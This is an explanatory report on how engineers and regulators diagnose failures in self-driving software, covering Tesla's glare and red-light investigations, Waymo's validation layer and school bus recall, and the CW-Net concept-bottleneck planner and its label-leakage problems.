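This is a weak result even by Tesla's own account. The company apparently found no reason to think that the update would have made a difference in six of the nine crashes. In the other three, it might have warned the driver one second earlier, when the sun was perhaps dazzling the driver too. Uber could state when its revised software would have classified the woman in Tempe and begun to brake, but NHTSA's public documents contain no such times for Tesla's update.

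Catching all nine crashes would not have proved that the detector works either, because developers can adjust a detector until it catches the crashes they already know about. A better test would use crashes and near misses the developers had not seen, along with many hours of driving in harmless glare to count false alarms.

NHTSA has also asked how much Tesla expected each update to reduce the crash rate, and how much the rate actually fell. With so few crashes, the actual reduction is hard to measure. Suppose there were nine crashes before an update and four over the same distance afterwards. If the update had no effect, and each of the 13 crashes was equally likely to happen before or after it, there would still be four or fewer afterwards about 13 percent of the time.

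The crash count is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying these crashes uniformly, and the agency believes some may be missing for parts of the period. If a company gets better at finding its crashes just as it releases a repair, the repair will look less effective than it is.

After the Tempe crash, Uber corrected the faulty tracking rule, whereas NHTSA describes Tesla's update only as a change to the detector. If Tesla changed nothing else, the network may still drive into glare as before, and safety depends on whether the driver responds to the warning.

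Tesla says it has another remedy, which it calls direct photon counting and presented in April 2025 as a fix for glare. NHTSA has asked which cars have it and whether it would have improved detection in each crash.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate preliminary evaluation of traffic violations. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and nobody killed. Most often, the car ran a red light or moved into an oncoming lane. Moving into an oncoming lane could be related to the flexibility that Elluswamy praised at the puddle, though nothing public shows that this is the cause. A network without a fixed rule against driving on the wrong side of the road has to determine each time whether crossing over is acceptable, and it may get this wrong.

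Several of the red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since addressed the problem there. How it did so is not public. A corrected map might have helped only in Joppa, while retraining the network could have improved driving at other intersections or made it worse at some of them.

In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the violation. The request covers how FSD classified the traffic light, whether that classification was correct, what movement FSD planned and what caused the failure. Tesla could compile a timeline like the one for Tempe from FSD's readable outputs, but if it showed a red-light output and the car then driving through the light, it would not explain why. The network may have responded to a green light for the next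 lane, or to an adjacent car setting off. At least some of the Teslas seem to have stopped completely before entering on red, which makes such explanations plausible but does not prove any of them.

### Two cars that stopped on the freeway

Two drivers died in October 2025 after their Teslas stopped in moving traffic. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) summarises the cases, which Electrek matched to Tesla's crash reports in August 2026. On October 6, a truck hit a 2020 Model 3 in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida. On October 31, just after 3 a.m., a pickup hit another 2020 Model 3 on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona.

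Florida troopers could not explain why the first car had stopped, according to Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*. Tesla's reports on both crashes list its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged", which means the company confirmed from the car's data that it was in use. The reports don't show whether the system was FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver assistance. Tesla also blacked out the description of each crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's intended area of use.

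TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* notes that the rule behind these reports covers any crash in which driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of the impact, so the label alone doesn't establish that the system stopped the car. The system may have braked for something that wasn't there, or it may have stopped on purpose because the driver no longer responded, which is conceivable at three in the morning. The driver could also have braked. Investigators could probably distinguish these cases using the cars' logs, without interpreting the network's activations.

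### What disclosure could settle

On June 19, 2026, a Model 3 ran into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary account, confirms that he had engaged FSD but adds that he manually overrode it before the crash. According to Fortune (2026), he had pressed the accelerator all the way down. Investigators used the car's pedal data to identify the override and did not need to explain the network's decisions.

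The public has no explanation for the two cars that stopped, mainly because Tesla treats the relevant details as confidential business information. The Dutch regulator that approved FSD also sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. A company could be just as secretive about a modular system, and Tesla could end much of this secrecy by publishing the logs.

NHTSA can require Tesla to provide information that the public doesn't see, but it has had to wait for answers. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) is part of an audit of crash reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crashes. In the two defect investigations, the agency has given Tesla more time to respond. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extends the deadlines for answers on individual crashes and for updates in the visibility investigation, and NHTSA's *Memo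 Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) covers the investigation of traffic violations. The visibility investigation was still open in August 2026, when NHTSA extended its deadlines, and the audit and the traffic violations investigation were still open in March. It is unclear whether any federal investigation covers the two cars that stopped.

| Inquiry | Cars covered | Incidents when NHTSA opened the current stage | Latest known step |
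|---|---|---|---|
| Poor visibility | 3.2 million | 9 crashes, 1 death | Deadline for key answers moved to September 23, 2026 |
| Traffic violations | 2.9 million | 58 incidents, including 14 crashes | Deadline for some answers moved to April 13, 2026 |
| Late crash reports | – | – | Still open in March 2026 |

If Tesla handed over everything it had on a crash in glare, investigators would first have to check the raw images. If the sun had saturated the pixels where the vehicle ahead should have appeared, no network could have detected it from those images, whether or not people could interpret the network. A modular system with the same cameras would also have missed the vehicle, although its log would show an empty list of objects.

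More or better sensors could help in that case. Radar doesn't depend on visible light, so it can measure the distance to a vehicle that glare hides from a camera. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages in which Musk conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. He argued that no such radar existed, and that ordinary radar added more noise than useful information. Electrek disputes the claim that no high-resolution radar existed. NHTSA is now asking for all the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The document's contents are not public, and Electrek's account of them is a guess. Tesla has also said that it changed the cameras on older vehicles, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*.

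If the vehicle ahead is visible in the images and the car still didn't brake, engineers can't tell why from the logs alone. They have to vary the glare and the vehicle's position to find out when the network starts to brake. Tesla is best placed to run this test because it has the network, the recordings and a simulator that can change one vehicle at a time. NHTSA has asked for every test and simulation related to the suspected defect, but Tesla has not said publicly whether it has run this one.

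## Waymo's readable intermediate outputs and separate safety check

Glare should be less of a problem for Waymo's robotaxis, which have lidar and radar as well as cameras. But they have no driver to step in when the software chooses a bad path. Waymo instead relies on a second program, a validation layer, which checks each trajectory the driving model proposes and can reject it before the car follows it.

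Waymo has described the design in two posts, the first of which, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, appeared on December 9, 2025. A spokesperson told Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, that the company wanted to show AI researchers how its technology differs from its competitors'. The second post, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, followed in August 2026. Both posts are partly advertising, and neither gives test results for individual components. They are good evidence of what the components are, but they show little about how well each one works.

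### From the sensors to an approved path

Suppose a Waymo car is following the cyclist towards the delivery van. A network called the Sensor Fusion Encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs a list of objects and their attributes, and embeddings, which are vectors of numbers whose meaning the network learned in training. According to Understanding AI, each object probably has its own vector, as in a research system Waymo published in 2024. The cyclist's vector might then include the position of her head, which a hand-designed record could easily leave out.

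A second network, a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, handles scenes that require general knowledge. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lanes beside it may be clear, so the car could physically drive past, but the network can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. The network is too slow to control the car and poor at judging space, so it only supplies hints.

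A third network, the World Decoder, receives the outputs of the other two. It predicts what the cyclist and other road users will do, produces a detailed map and generates trajectories for the car. It also generates signals for checking those trajectories.

Waymo trains the three networks together, so an error in the decoder's path also changes how the other two represent the scene. The embeddings carry information from one network to the next, much as UniAD's queries do. Besides the embeddings, the system produces objects, attributes and road elements that a person can read.

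The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains a smaller "student" model with a similar structure to reproduce the large model's behaviour, and installs the student instead. An engineer who finds the cause of an error in the large model still has to check that the student makes the error for the same reason.

Now suppose the small model proposes passing the cyclist at once. The validation layer compares the path with physical limits and traffic laws, and rejects it if it breaks one or risks a collision. Waymo hasn't published the list of checks, but one of them could be a test of stopping distance. A car at speed v that starts braking after a delay r and then slows at a steady rate a can stop within a gap g only if

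v r + v² / (2a) ≤ g

At 12 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 18 metres to stop. A path that has the car still travelling at that speed 15 metres behind the van, with no room to go around, fails the test, and nobody has to know why the network proposed it. Waymo doesn't explain what happens after a rejection, such as whether the car tries another of the decoder's paths or brakes.

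Traffic laws are harder to check than stopping distances. The car may have to cross the centre line to get past the van, and a check that never allowed this would leave it stuck. The layer therefore needs some way to handle exceptions, which may be why Waymo calls it "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning and techniques inspired by generative AI.

### The critic and the simulator

The validation layer checks each path just before the car drives it. Waymo looks for faults afterwards with a model it calls the Critic, which scores driving for safety, obedience to traffic law and comfort. The fleet drives millions of miles a week, far more than people could review, so the Critic picks out the stretches that deserve attention.

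Once the Critic has flagged a bad manoeuvre, Waymo generates a better one for the same situation and trains the driving model on it. The new version drives in a closed-loop simulator, where surrounding traffic reacts to it, and the Critic checks whether the fault has gone. It must also pass a separate safety review before it goes on the road. The simulator can also produce artificial camera and lidar data from the compact list of objects, so Waymo can replay a scene in the rain or at night. In a second, faster loop, Waymo trains the driving model in the simulator by reinforcement learning, rewarding and penalising its actions.

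None of these steps requires anyone to find out why the car drove badly. The car may therefore handle the original scene correctly but still have the fault, as with openpilot at the motorway exit.

The August post warns that without a good critic, a driving model risks "grading its own homework". Waymo's arrangement reduces that risk but doesn't eliminate it, because the driving model, the simulator and the Critic are all built on the same foundation model. If that model is poor at telling a school bus's flashing lights from steady ones, the simulator may render them badly and the Critic may miss a car that fails to stop for them. Waymo trains each of the three for its own task and also uses feedback from riders and local communities, which doesn't share the foundation model's weaknesses.

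### The case against a black box

In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says purely end-to-end designs fall short of the company's "safety bar" for a fleet as large as its own. His reason is that even the largest models sometimes produce false information, and a car cannot go back and try again after an error.

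The argument for a separate check is strong for large fleets. An error that occurs once in a million miles is too rare to show up in most tests, but a fleet that drives several million miles a week will make it every few days. Retraining after each error fixes the cases that have already happened. Methods for looking inside a network have so far explained errors one at a time, if at all. A separate check can limit what the car does whatever the network computes, including in situations nobody has thought to test. Engineers can also examine the check by itself, which is less work than examining the whole driving model.

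Waymo tried the alternative in its research model EMMA, which mapped camera images directly to trajectories. Its researchers reported that EMMA required a lot of computation and was poor at spatial reasoning. Co-chief executive Dolgov told Understanding AI that such a design makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

However, EMMA was an early prototype, and Waymo has not published a comparison between its current system and a pure end-to-end model of the same size, so outsiders cannot verify its conclusion. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would favour the company with the longest head start. Waymo's argument is also only a case for checking the planner's output, which leaves the planner itself about as hard to read as before. A competitor could add a similar check to a pure end-to-end model, as long as the check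 received a list of objects.

### What the check can miss

That list is the weak point because if the encoder fails to detect the van, the gap g in the stopping test is too large, and a path straight into the van passes. According to Waymo's December account, the readable outputs that make validation possible and the decoder's signals both come from the driving model, although Waymo calls the layer "independent". Waymo does not say whether the layer also has sources of its own.

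The safety layer can be much less effective when it shares the encoder's errors. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous path on one trip in 10,000, and the layer misses one in 100 of those paths. If the two fail independently, a dangerous path gets past the layer on one trip in a million. But suppose half of the dangerous paths arise because the encoder missed an object, and the layer relies on the encoder's list of objects. The layer will miss all of those paths, so a dangerous path will get through on about one trip in 20,000, which is 50 times as often. Real figures for Waymo's layer are not public.

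Recalls give some idea of which errors get past the safety checks. In 2026 Waymo recalled software that could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. The NHTSA notice describes the planned repair as an update to detect when the car is in such a zone. A rule against driving through construction zones has little effect if the car doesn't recognise them.

A car may recognize a hazard and still not respond safely. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars could detect a possibly impassable flooded lane on a higher-speed road and then slow down without stopping. An engineer who saw the flood correctly marked in the log would know that the sensors had worked, but would still have to find out why the planner did not stop the car and why the validation layer, if it had a rule for floods, allowed the path.

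The August post uses a police officer's hand signals at a collision as its example of a scene the vision-language model helps the car understand. Three months later, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A second recall the same day covered the same cars because they had entered closed freeway lanes.

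The readable outputs have the same limit as UniAD's and openpilot's. The decoder works from embeddings, so a correct box around the cyclist doesn't prove that the cyclist affected the path. In Waymo's system, though, the box does affect which paths are rejected if the layer uses it for that check. An engineer could then learn from the log that the layer rejected a path because it came within 40 centimetres of the cyclist, but not why the network proposed that path. To the extent that the layer is itself learned, some of its rejections may be just as hard to explain.

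### How different Tesla and Wayve really are

Understanding AI argues that Waymo, Tesla and Wayve exaggerate their differences. Without its Sensor Fusion Encoder, Waymo's system would look very much like Tesla's and that of Wayve, a startup that trains a single model for the whole driving task. Wayve's diagram also includes a "safety expert sub-system". Wayve has written about an emergency reflex that can draw on additional sensors, but Understanding AI could not find out how it works.

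Neither company seems to have replied directly to Waymo's August post. Both generally argue that simple designs improve most as data and computing power grow, so extra modules will eventually hold a system back. Wayve adds that a single network adapts more easily to new cities. Waymo's Anguelov says he will use whatever works best, and admits that there is no consensus on whether a driving system should be one component or several.

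Waymo's, Tesla's and Wayve's systems are most alike in how they choose a path. In all three, a learned network chooses it using internal numbers that nobody can read. Tesla's engineers can also view a map of the objects around the car. Waymo differs in its sensors and in having publicly described a separate program that can overrule the network on any path. If Wayve's subsystem does the same, this safety check sets Waymo apart less than its post implies.

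### The school bus recall

In autumn 2025, Waymo cars in Austin and Atlanta drove past school buses that had stopped for children with their red lights flashing. American drivers have to stop for such a bus, with few exceptions. The case is a useful test because Waymo had readable outputs, full logs and a validation layer that it says covers traffic law.

Austin's school district counted 19 violations in the first months of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one of them, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on October 17 (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

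Waymo gave its diagnosis in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. Its cars have features to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on to let the bus proceed. The features predated the release and had not caused this behavior before.

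| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | Date of the release with the new prediction method, which most cars receive in mid-September |
| September 22 | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph for a bus and then drives on |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such cases and identify the behaviour |
| October 30 | Waymo decides to release a repair outside its normal schedule |
| November 5 to 17 | All affected cars receive the repair |
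| December 10 | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

The debugging seems to have gone well. Every car had new software eight weeks after the first known case, and the explanation is as specific as the one for Tempe. It links a changed prediction to a wrong conclusion about the bus, and that conclusion to the car's movement. No collisions resulted. Waymo found the September case through its own monitoring, not a citation, although it established only later that this case was the first.

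The readable outputs may have contributed less to the diagnosis than they seem to have. A particular release introduced the fault, so even with an opaque model, engineers could have run the same logs through the old and new versions and seen which one drove past the bus. They would have needed some readable output to learn that the car had calculated it was in the way. The recall report doesn't describe how they established this.

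Philip Koopman, who has worked on automated vehicle safety for about 30 years, doubts the diagnosis. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he objects that many of the videos show cars that don't visibly stop or even slow, whereas Waymo's account concerns cars that were stopped or stopping. In at least one case, the car stopped only when it was almost past the bus. If he is right, there was a second fault, perhaps in recognising the bus's signals. The form is consistent with this, since it mentions "other enhancements" around school buses in the same update without saying what they repaired.

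Koopman also speculates that Waymo had moved to end-to-end learning, which he expects to handle ordinary driving well but to be "unruly" when developers try to correct rare cases. The recall report does not confirm this or rule it out. It describes the repair as a change of priorities, so that staying stopped for a school bus now ranks above making way for another vehicle. Waymo could have made that change by editing a rule or by retraining a network.

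Either way, the described change corrects how the car acts on the wrong conclusion. The report doesn't say whether Waymo also corrected the prediction that led to it. If it didn't, a car could still wrongly calculate that it is blocking a fire engine and move when it should wait. Engineers with a readable diagnosis at least know what to search for in the logs to find such cases.

The validation layer apparently didn't prevent these violations. If it was already in the cars that autumn, it either had no check for stopped school buses, had the wrong information about the lights and the stop arm, or made the same exception for priority vehicles as the planner. Each would need a different repair, but the recall report doesn't mention the layer.

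### Violations after the update

On November 5, Waymo wrote to the Austin district that software updates were in place. Five of the 19 violations happened after that letter. Some may have involved cars that didn't have the updates yet, since Waymo was installing them until November 17. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were being picked up and dropped off. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, a November 24 email from NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked whether Waymo had complied and whether it had developed a suitable software fix. The district's police chief said Waymo declined to stop operating.

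By the middle of January the district's count had risen to 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The recall report shows that Waymo had already installed the software when it filed the form, so the November update and the December recall were the same repair. The district and Koopman treat them as two failed attempts, but only one repair is documented, and it did not end the violations.

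At least one of the later cases had a different immediate cause, a remote worker's wrong answer. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading students and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs these events from video and the exchange of messages. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

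Investigators could explain this case without access to the network's activations, and retraining the planner would not have corrected the worker's answer. A validation layer might have done so if it had independently detected the stop arms and been allowed to overrule a person. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. It is also investigating another violation in Austin on March 25, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

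Waymo argues that its cars do better than human drivers. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes its chief safety officer on the company's record of few pedestrian injuries, but that record doesn't measure whether the cars stop for school buses. Koopman estimates that Waymo's cars in Austin were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at this one task. He compares 24 violations by about 200 robotaxis with roughly 7,000 by the vehicles of a population of about 700,000. The comparison is rough because a robotaxi probably spends far more of the day on the road than a private car. His other comparison is more relevant to debugging. About 98 percent of the people ticketed in the first semester did not receive a second ticket, but ticketing a robotaxi changes nothing until engineers find the fault, which every car with the same software shares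 until then.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA will assess whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo linked 12 citations to the original fault, all from before November 17, 2025. If NHTSA's count includes those 12, it must also include at least 13 later incidents.

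The repair may still have had some effect. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while NHTSA could have collected later incidents for most of a year, so the number per week may well have fallen. Waymo's fleet also changed in size. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires a witness. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's buses have cameras that film passing cars, whereas the reports from Atlanta depend on someone seeing the violation.

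Waymo could probably establish for each later incident whether the car had detected the bus's signals, whether it had again calculated that it was in the way, and whether the validation layer had approved the path. NHTSA asked for this kind of evidence in a separate investigation, opened after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. It requested video alongside the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users, with a short explanation of each decision. If these did not make the car's behaviour fully interpretable, Waymo was to add more views of the car's perception and planning. The space for the answer is blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

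## A planner that must decide through named concepts

Waymo's engineers can't tell from a correct box around a cyclist whether she affected the planned path. The robotaxi company Motional and researchers at MIT tried to remove this uncertainty by rebuilding the last step of a planner so that it has to choose between paths using named concepts, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle". *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, called CW-Net (concept-wrapper network). The paper first appeared as a preprint, and Nature published a revised version on September 2, 2026.

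### How the planner scores its options

In these studies, a separate perception module gives the planner a list of detected objects, along with the map, the route and the car's own state. The planner is learned, but it is part of a modular system and doesn't receive camera images, so the results don't show whether the method would work on an end-to-end model that starts from pixels.

Suppose the car is again following the cyclist towards the delivery van. One network, G, proposes k candidate trajectories, τ₁ to τₖ, which might include hanging back and passing at once. A second network, H, condenses the scene s into a list of numbers, h. A third, E, combines h with each candidate, and a final layer, R, turns the result into a single reward:

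zᵢ = E(h, τᵢ)

rᵢ = R(zᵢ)

The car follows the candidate path with the highest reward. The planner learned its rewards from 80 hours of expert driving by inverse reinforcement learning. Training adjusted the network until it assigned higher rewards to paths closer to the human driver's.

If the car passes the cyclist too early, an engineer can see that passing had the highest reward, but not why, because the numbers in zᵢ have no labels. CW-Net leaves G, H and E exactly as they were and replaces R with two new layers. The first, a concept classifier C, computes a score for each named concept. The second, a new reward layer R′, receives only those scores:

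cᵢ = C(zᵢ)

r′ᵢ = R′(cᵢ)

Kenny and colleagues trained the new layers to match the concept scores to labels for the type of scene and, at the same time, to make the rewards favour the trajectory the original planner would have chosen. R′ takes only the concept scores as input, so the planner can rank one path above another only if their scores differ. Researchers call this design a concept bottleneck. Openpilot's lane lines and UniAD's boxes do not constrain the path in this way.

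Adding CW-Net had almost no effect on driving performance. In closed-loop simulations on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded driving, the planner's scores with and without CW-Net differed by less than 1 percent on every measure. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) gives the same margin for the Nature version. The original planner was competitive with the top entries in the nuPlan challenge, though somewhat weak at setting off from a standstill. Tomov, an engineer at Motional, describes it as an earlier experimental planner with "notable gaps". The scores are therefore limited evidence about a current robotaxi, but the gaps gave the team real errors to explain.

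### Three unexpected stops

Kenny and colleagues installed CW-Net in a Motional car and tested it on a closed course and a private lot. A safety driver sat at the wheel, with a support engineer and a researcher on board. A screen showed the detected objects, the planned path and the concept scores as percentages.

In the first case, the car kept stopping just before a pick-up and drop-off zone, and the driver assumed the zone was the reason. The screen showed a high score for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car further from some parked cars and switched self-driving back on, the score fell and the car set off. Had the driver kept blaming the zone, they would have been surprised the next time the car stopped beside parked cars somewhere else, and engineers might have searched the map data for the fault.

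This evidence is weaker than it looks, because moving the car also changed its position relative to everything else, including the zone. The car was also running a variant of CW-Net in which the concept classifier ran alongside the original reward layer and did not influence the choice of path. The display was therefore a probe like those on the indoor robots. It gave the driver a good idea for an experiment but could not show that the planner used the concept.

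In a second, cleaner test at another spot, the car reliably braked next to a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When Kenny and colleagues removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place. To compare the two runs, they aligned the recordings by stretching them in time, then measured the distance between the curves. The distance was 1.12 for the concept score and 1.6 for the speed, whereas random pairs of events averaged more than 200.

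The cone therefore did not cause the braking. An engineer who believed the driver might have retrained the planner on hundreds of recordings of cones without fixing the problem. The researchers say that the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle, meaning that it matched the scene to training scenes with that label. It is still unknown why this stretch of track resembled those scenes. Tomov writes that the explanation eventually helped the team resolve the problem, but does not say what they changed.

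In the third test, the car stopped safely for a cyclist whether he was crossing, swaying or standing still. This gave the driver good reason to think that the planner was taking the cyclist into account, but the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 percent throughout. The driver gradually noticed the low score and began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds, which also kept the car slower afterwards. A later analysis found that the perception module had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no input for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit him. A rule-based backup, similar in function to Waymo's validation layer, had overruled the planner and stopped the car.

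This planner would have passed an evaluation that only counted collisions. The low score exposed a dangerous fault that correct behaviour had hidden, which is the best argument for CW-Net from the three tests. But the score did not identify the fault. Kenny and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained too few cyclists, or that the loss function they used to compensate for rare concepts may have been ineffective. More recordings of cyclists would not have helped, because the planner could not receive cyclists as input. The team needed the later analysis to find this problem, though a simple log of each time the backup overruled the planner would also have pointed to it.

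### Drivers who can predict the car

The safety driver changed his behaviour in the cyclist test because he had a more accurate mental model of what the planner could do. CW-Net's developers hope that better mental models will make supervised driving safer, since a person who expects a mistake can slow down or take over sooner.

A single driver on a private track is weak evidence for this, so the team also ran experiments online. In the preprint, 120 people followed reconstructions of the three track tests. One group received CW-Net's explanation and the other a generic one. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken first impression. Agreement was much lower with CW-Net's explanation, averaging 3.37 compared with 5.46 for the generic one. However, this measures whether an explanation changes people's minds, and a false one might have done so just as well.

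The Nature version reports different experiments, in which people predict what the car will do, so their answers can be checked. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, one involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another analysed 99 people who passed attention checks, and compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. The concept explanations improved predictions, including in surprising events. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* adds that the scenes came from real roads in Las Vegas. But a person was driving the car when they were recorded, so the experiment shows that the concepts help people anticipate events but gives little evidence about whether the concepts would control a car well in traffic.

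Nobody has yet shown that CW-Net prevents crashes. To avoid a crash, a driver would have to notice the reading, understand it and act on it in time. The test driver could repeat the same manoeuvre on the track until he noticed that the cyclist score never changed, but on a road he might have only one chance. At 30 mph, a car covers more than 13 metres during a one-second glance at a screen. The developers acknowledge on their project page that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages and that a commercial display would have to avoid distracting them.

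A display can also create false confidence. A driver who sees 95 percent for "close to cyclist" may relax, but the score doesn't measure how much room the car will leave, because the reward layer might give that concept very little weight.

A robotaxi has no driver to warn, so the explanations are mainly useful to engineers, who can study the scores after a trip. They need to know whether each score measures the concept named in its label.

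### How far to trust the labels

Kenny told MIT News that CW-Net's causal faithfulness provides "certain guarantees around the explanations". That faithfulness means each path's reward depends only on the concept scores. It does not ensure that the score called "close to cyclist" measures closeness to a cyclist, and the classifier's record is poor.

In the preprint, the classifier's mean accuracy on held-out data was 54 percent. When it reported a concept, its report matched the label 23 percent of the time (its precision), and it caught 77 percent of the labelled cases (its recall). For a concept with these figures, the classifier would raise about 258 false alarms for every 77 cases it caught.

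These numbers may not apply to the Nature version. MIT News reports that the team trained the concept classifier on 130 million labelled examples and says it identifies concepts accurately, but neither MIT nor Motional gives an accuracy figure. The Rundown notes that the published supplement still shows classification errors.

Across the track tests, the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" tended to spike when the car slowed down. Given the many false alarms, the score may have come to represent any situation in which the original planner would brake, which could also explain the phantom vehicle. If so, saying that the car stopped because it was approaching a stopped vehicle would mean little more than saying it stopped because the situation called for stopping.

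The design gives another reason for doubt. According to the preprint, the labels describe the type of scene, so hanging back and passing immediately are both "close to cyclist". But the new reward layer receives only each candidate's concept scores. If those scores contained only the information in the labels, every candidate in a scene would get the same reward, and the planner could not choose between them. CW-Net does choose, and drives almost exactly as well as the original, so its scores must differ between candidates in ways that the labels don't specify. Some of these differences may be sensible, such as a higher cyclist score for a path that passes very near the cyclist, but others may be unrelated to the concept's name.

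This also affects how to read the display, which shows the scores only for the chosen path. Suppose the reward layer subtracts twice the cyclist score and once the stopped-vehicle score:

| Candidate | Close to cyclist | Approaching stopped vehicle | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hang back | 0.3 | 0.6 | −1.2 |
| Pass at once | 0.8 | 0.7 | −2.3 |

The car hangs back mainly because of the cyclist, who accounts for 1.0 of the 1.1 points separating the scores of the two candidate paths. But the screen shows 30 percent for the cyclist and 60 percent for the stopped van, so a driver would conclude that the car was reacting mainly to the van. Engineers could avoid this mistake by also looking at the scores of the rejected paths.

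### Information that passes under a concept's name

When a concept score carries information that its label doesn't account for, researchers speak of leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, expresses one form of it as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ is the network's representation of it, and Y is the correct final answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The representation leaks if it reveals more about the answer than the true concept does.

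*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns that even accurate concepts can leak. It proposes testing for leakage by predicting the answer from the least relevant concepts, once with their true values and once with the network's scores. If the scores predict the answer better, they contain extra information. For example, a person reading the screen may treat scores of 0.58 and 0.62 for "close to cyclist" as the same, but the layer above can use the difference as a signal.

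One remedy is to round every score to yes or no before the final layer receives it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an improvised way of limiting the information. Rounding would work poorly in CW-Net because many candidates would then have identical answers, and the planner would have to break the ties at random.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shows that the names of a model's concepts can matter little to its accuracy. The researchers shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that a picture of a truck might carry the labels of a frog, and retrained several image classifiers. A model that depends on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing. Two of the models fell to about that level, but a third, LF-CBM, remained almost as accurate as it had been with the correct labels.

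The same test would take fairly little compute for CW-Net, since only the two new layers need retraining. Engineers could shuffle the labels among the driving scenes and measure how well the car drives. If it still came within 1 percent of the original planner, its good driving results would not be evidence that the planner reasons with the named concepts. CW-Net is attractive because it offers an explanation without driving worse, but we would expect the same result if the concept scores carried the old planner's information under new names.

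Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is still worth having. A list of concepts is almost always incomplete, and a strict model, which may use nothing else, lacks whatever the list omits. In one experiment on identifying bird species with only 22 named concepts, a strict model was right 47.6 percent of the time. A model with 500 additional, unnamed numbers reached 73.3 percent and recognised the named concepts about equally well. The argument is persuasive for driving, because no list of scene types is likely to include a cyclist's glance over her shoulder, and few people would want a car that drives worse so that its explanations are complete.

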